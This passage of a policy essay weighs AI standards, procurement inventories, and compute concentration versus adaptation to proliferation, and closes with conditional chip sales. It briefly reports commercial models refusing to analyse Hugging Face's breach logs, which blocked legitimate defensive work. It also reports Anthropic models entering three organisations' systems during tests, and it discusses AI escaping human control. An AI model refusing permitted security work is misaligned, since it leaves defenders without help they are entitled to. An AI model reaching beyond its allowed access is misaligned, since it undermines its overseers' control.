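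### The standards available for AI

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They missed the April 2025 deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation that October. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and a main reason it gave was that companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards were ready. For general-purpose models, the voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply until harmonised standards exist.

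The best-known international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers how organisations manage AI. It requires them to assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, run internal audits and correct what they find. An accredited body can certify an organisation, usually for three years with yearly check-ups. The standard applies equally to a developer with 100,000 chips and a clinic that subscribes to an AI service. But the certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any model. Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025, more than a year before its models entered three organisations' systems during tests. The European drafters wrote a separate quality standard partly because ISO/IEC 42001 centres on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act centres on people's health, safety and rights.

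NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) organises similar work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It is free, voluntary and deliberately general, so two companies can both claim to follow it while doing different things. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024, and CAISI tests models and develops methods for measuring them.

Officials can also waste a standard by not publishing it. In August 2026 the White House declined to release a framework for testing AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The companies that reviewed it may follow it, but a hospital can't put it in a contract, and an outside auditor can't check anyone against it.

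### Procurement rules and inventories of models

Governments are large buyers, and they can set conditions for their own purchases without regulating the whole market. Guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 requires most federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. For uses that seriously affect people's rights or safety, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight, whichever model they run. An agency that doesn't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver.

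Purchasing rules can also exclude a supplier. Since 2020, American agencies have generally been barred from contracting with companies that use telecoms equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Congressional investigators raised the alarm in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House committees treat this history as a warning about acting too late.

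Downloaded models are harder to trace than radio masts, and one of the five groups of recommendations in the committees' November 2026 report is titled "Know What Is Running". A useful inventory would record each model's base model and version, where it came from, any changes made to it, the products that use it, the person responsible and the date of the last test. For an unaltered copy, the company can also store a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Identical files have the same hash, so a match shows which model is running. Even slight fine-tuning changes the hash completely, so the company must then rely on the supplier's account of where the model came from. Federal buyers already have a precedent in the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. An executive order promoted it in 2021 after hackers had reached agencies through a supplier's update.

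Procurement conditions apply to a supplier's own suppliers only if each company in the chain passes them on. If an agency buys a chatbot from a firm that rents its model from a host, and the host fine-tuned a Chinese open-weight model, the agency needs three accurate declarations. A buyer who discovers a false declaration can penalize it as a breach of contract, but no one has that remedy for a false name on a downloaded file.

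### Who checks the deployer

A standard can bind the organisation that uses a model, wherever the model came from and however little compute it took to train. A hospital in Lyon that uses software built on a fine-tuned Chinese model can test the software on its own patients' data, have a doctor review the results, keep logs and turn the software off if it performs badly.

Whether the hospital does any of this depends on someone checking. Even for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act lets most suppliers assess their own compliance. Outside certifiers are mainly involved in biometrics and in products such as medical devices. National authorities can inspect afterwards, but they learn of most systems only through registration, complaints or incident reports. Certificates have the same weakness, because a buyer who asks for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but doesn't read it learns very little.

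Small firms are the hardest to cover by audit. A ten-person company that sells software for screening job applicants may be unable to pay for certification, and no inspector is likely to visit. A simpler obligation would suit it better, such as running a short published test that customers can repeat. Its larger customers could enforce this through their contracts. Companies that sell directly to the public have no such customers, so consumer-protection authorities would have to spot-check them, as food inspectors do with restaurants.

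Local authorities can regulate a European importer of a foreign model or an American cloud company that hosts one, and either can lose business if the model fails a test. A foreign developer that only posts its weights online may have no local partner. Its model then comes under a standard only when an identifiable organisation uses it, and criminal groups running the same model will not seek certification.

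## Whether to keep computing power concentrated or prepare for its spread

To limit what criminal groups can do with AI, governments can control chips to try to keep anyone from building the most dangerous models, or they can assume that such models will spread and try to make misuse less damaging. Few people in this debate want only one of these approaches, and they disagree mainly about how long control can last.

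### How governments could lose the option of restraint

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He has in mind an international agreement that would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP, move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade. People could keep using existing models.

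The plan focuses on training because a finished model needs so few chips to run. Once a "catastrophically dangerous" model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Barnett defines the term broadly to include models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help someone build such a model, or be modified to do either.

He describes 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, in four groups, and rates how easily governments could undo each one.

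| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of chips already sold, or of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new paradigms and inference scaling | Training across scattered sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | | |
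| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company lobbying; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence |

Algorithms got their rating because nobody can make researchers forget a method. A dangerous model is hard to undo even if its developer never releases it and deletes it in good faith, because ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves checkpoints. A rival government would have no way to confirm that every copy was gone.

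The rating for hardware is less settled than the table suggests. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but writes that their widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". He thinks governments with enough political support could recover chips hidden in secret facilities.

For now he recommends measures that would keep the option open at a fairly low cost. Governments would trace existing chips and require new chips to report their location in order to work. They would steer small buyers towards renting, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres, and allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections. They would also fund monitoring technology that can withstand attack by a state, and require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips.

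Most of these measures act on hardware, but the developments Barnett considers nearly impossible to reverse are in algorithms and models. He leaves restrictions on research for the later agreement, so algorithms would keep improving until governments reached it. Chip tracking still gains some time, since by the earlier estimate a tenfold shortage of chips would delay a hidden developer by seven months to two years.

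Barnett admits that nobody can say where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning is sound for steps that impose little burden, such as reporting, but it is a weaker basis for more burdensome ones, because the same uncertainty would justify almost any restriction at any time.

### Planning for models that have already spread

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the assumptions behind most AI rules the "Big Compute" paradigm, in which dangerous models are large, expensive and easy to find. He expects small, hidden, modified and open-weight models, some trained on scattered hardware, to break those assumptions. Regulators would then lose track of who has which capabilities, have far more people and countries to police, and be unable to take back published models. Kembery suggests thinking of a high-water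 mark instead of a frontier, because older models below the mark could still become dangerous with new tools or further training.

He still sees a role for regulating compute. He argues that small models make modest amounts of it more important, so platforms that pool scattered chips might have to register anyone who uses more than a set amount. He also wants to limit who can see the most sensitive algorithms and to restrict information that can be used to draw dangerous abilities out of existing models. These limits need the cooperation of the laboratories that publish, and several of the most important ones are now in China.

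In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. She thinks chip controls help only with the frontier. She compares a permanent ban on a fixed capability to nuclear controls in a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year. In that world, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

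Toner would instead use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer", and Heim and Pilz call it the "critical period". Power companies could use it to strengthen their networks, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier.

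*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion. The paper, co-authored by Lennart Heim, a leading advocate of compute governance, presents adaptation as a complement to limits on diffusion, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more opposed to denying access. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that denial concentrates the market and leaves society depending on a single barrier. If many products run on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer measures that would help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems,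 incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also cautiously favour open releases, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control.

Pilz and colleagues come closest to combining the two approaches. They want governments to examine the developers with the most compute, who will probably find dangerous capabilities first, and to require them to share what they learn. Governments would use this early warning to restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment. If a capability turned out to be too dangerous to defend against, leading developers could pause together. But the pause would become less effective as training got cheaper and more developers caught up. Extending it would require global oversight of compute, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even this would give full control.

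### Whether the worst harms need a frontier model

Controls on large training runs can address catastrophes that require the strongest model in the world, but mostly not those that a two-year-old model could cause. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a paper on AI that takes little compute, calls compute an increasingly limited proxy for risk. Sastry and colleagues, who support compute governance, partly agree. They advise governments to regulate only specialised AI chips, to spare consumers, and they accept that risky capabilities will increasingly be within reach of "ungovernable" compute.

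Hacking and help with known pathogens are already fixed capabilities in Toner's sense. She exempts the danger that AI systems escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people. The exemption is reasonable but temporary, because after a frontier developer first builds a model that can automate AI research, others will be able to build one for less. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about a model that its developer judges uncontrollable and refuses to use.

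Barnett's best argument for stopping the first dangerous training run is that adaptation comes too late if a single use of the resulting model is catastrophic. But the agreement he proposes would have to last while the compute needed for such a run kept falling. Only its restrictions on research would slow that fall, and inspectors would find those restrictions harder to verify than chip counts.

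### Whether defenders can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about computer security because defenders have absorbed powerful tools before. Fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until it fails, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor admit that an earlier transition was painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk again.

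Their own account of the economy makes the problem harder. They argue that AI changes workplaces slowly because organisations have to redesign how they work. This delay affects a hospital or an electricity company trying to adopt better defences but, they argue, not attackers.

Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that keeping a model private delays only people who have no substitute for it. A state agency might steal the weights or distil the model, while a small security team may have to wait. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's investigators asked commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the team used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. This is one incident, and Hugging Face still recommends keeping safeguards on commercial models,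 with a tested self-hosted model as a backup.

In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-equipped attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack an equivalent, so releasing the model immediately would have helped the defenders more. But it would also have helped petty criminals, who have almost no substitutes, so it could still be the worse choice.

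A compromise is to give selected defenders the model early. This creates a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Under Commey's assumptions the probability is:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is one divided by the average number of years defenders take to deploy protection, λ is the same rate for attackers seeking a substitute, and τ is the time before public release, in years. With attackers at Commey's baseline of λ = 0.95, the formula gives these chances of success:

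| Average time to deploy protection | Release after six months | Release after one year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 32% | 44% |
| Six months | 52% | 64% |
| Three months | 74% | 80% |

Doubling the head start raises the chance of success less than halving the time defenders need does. The exact percentages mean little, because nobody has measured these rates and the model assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later one. But the comparison suggests that funding faster repairs may be at least as valuable as withholding an AI model for longer.

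As Pilz and colleagues warned, biological attacks are harder to defend against, but they also require materials, equipment and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor would control these whether or not AI is involved, and Barnett's approach does not rule out such controls.

### How much time denial buys

Narayanan and Kapoor say that open-weight models and paid access leave a gap of at most a few months between the frontier and what the public can use. Toner allows a couple of years between when a capability needs a world-class cluster and when it can run on a gaming laptop. Both can be right, because someone renting a server can use a capability well before it fits on a laptop. Training a comparable model independently takes longer still.

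For most would-be attackers, then, the delay depends on when some laboratory publishes a good enough model. AISI put this delay at four to seven months for cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its tests between January and September 2025. Chip controls can lengthen it only by slowing the laboratories that publish, and by the estimate cited earlier, 879,000 extra chips would have moved Chinese developers ahead by about six weeks. Some open models are also too large for most people to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

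The value of a few months' delay depends on how fast AI improves. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. If that is right, a month's lead will contain more progress than it does now, and defenders will have less time to respond to each new danger. Toner says she doesn't like society's chances in such a world. Rapid algorithmic progress would also shorten the delay that denial provides, at the time when it is most needed.

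Governments have to use whatever delay they get to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American government has been poor at the patient work that resilience requires, such as funding repairs across thousands of institutions. A ban on a company's product needs fewer people to act, which helps explain its political appeal.

The two sides conflict most directly over open weights and small buyers. Barnett would keep chips in a few large data centres and prevent the release of any model that meets his definition of dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think such concentration makes society more fragile. They disagree much less over reporting. Barnett wants developers to report incidents and governments to protect whistleblowers, and Narayanan and Kapoor support both. Pilz and colleagues would make leading developers share information about risks.

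### Selling chips on conditions

Governments could use their control over chips to secure these reporting duties while that control lasts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to accumulate the chips needed for a frontier model. These developers would notify the government before starting a large training run, show that they could protect the model's weights, let auditors check how their data centres used their chips, and submit their safety tests. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would certify countries' rules, and only certified countries could import advanced chips.

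Belfield thinks chips give governments more leverage than nuclear supplies do. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the international control list for nuclear exports, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. He assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. He says the case for the institutions he discusses would be much weaker if that stopped being true, or if algorithms or distributed training improved enough.

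The United States already attaches conditions to chip sales. The January 2026 licences require buyers to screen remote users, and the November rule requires sellers to find out who a data centre's customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the November rule may also affect companies that finance data centres, so lenders have a reason to identify those customers too. These conditions cover where chips are and who uses them, but neither the licences nor the rule requires buyers to report AI incidents or accept audits of their models.

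A supplier has the most power before delivery, but it keeps some afterwards because a developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to buy again soon. The supplier can therefore enforce a promise made with one order by threatening to refuse the next. That threat weakens if the buyer can get similar chips from Huawei, and strict conditions give the buyer a reason to try. The threat doesn't work on a buyer who needs only 16 chips once.

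### Conditions that lapsed and conditions that lasted

Belfield expects institutions, once in place, to generate their own pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding. American experience with chips is mixed. The November rule closed the gap for rented chips but ended an earlier set of conditions. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, some data-centre companies could have earned a general authorisation to build abroad. In return, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), they would have had to report to BIS and keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. Holland & Knight lists this programme among the provisions BIS removed in November 2026. American suppliers still dominated the market, so the conditions ended because a new administration had a different policy.

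Controls on encryption software lapsed for a different reason. The American government had no scarce material to withhold. It restricted exports of the software in the 1990s and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of one algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid most of the controls. A government trying to control a model whose weights are public would also have no scarce material to withhold.

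The nuclear nonproliferation regime has lasted for decades, at great cost. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute its relative success to the difficulty of getting around the need for enriched uranium. The regime is therefore weak evidence that conditions on supply can outlast the scarcity they depend on. However, two cases from India show what happens when one supplier loses its leverage.

In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use but did not require international inspections. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, which it described as peaceful. India's Tarapur power station ran on American fuel under an agreement that included inspections. After the test, Congress demanded inspections of all of a customer's nuclear sites, India refused, and American deliveries ended. France took over the fuel supply in the 1980s,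 and the inspections at Tarapur continued.

At Tarapur, the condition was specific enough to check, an international agency checked it, and the replacement supplier wanted the same terms. Chip conditions could be written in a similar way and audited by a body outside the seller's government. Getting a replacement supplier to want the same terms would be harder. If Chinese manufacturers eventually offer comparable chips abroad, their customers will remain bound by the conditions only if China asks for them too. Barnett suggests that the two governments begin by exchanging information about the locations of their large data centres and the capabilities of their unreleased models.

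Within one country, legislators can turn a condition of chip access into an ordinary legal duty before the leverage from chip supply fades. For example, a company might first agree to report incidents to get chips. If a statute then requires reporting from every large developer, the duty no longer depends on the company needing more chips. A later legislature could still repeal the statute, but by then the company would have staff and records for reporting, and an interest in making its competitors bear the same cost.
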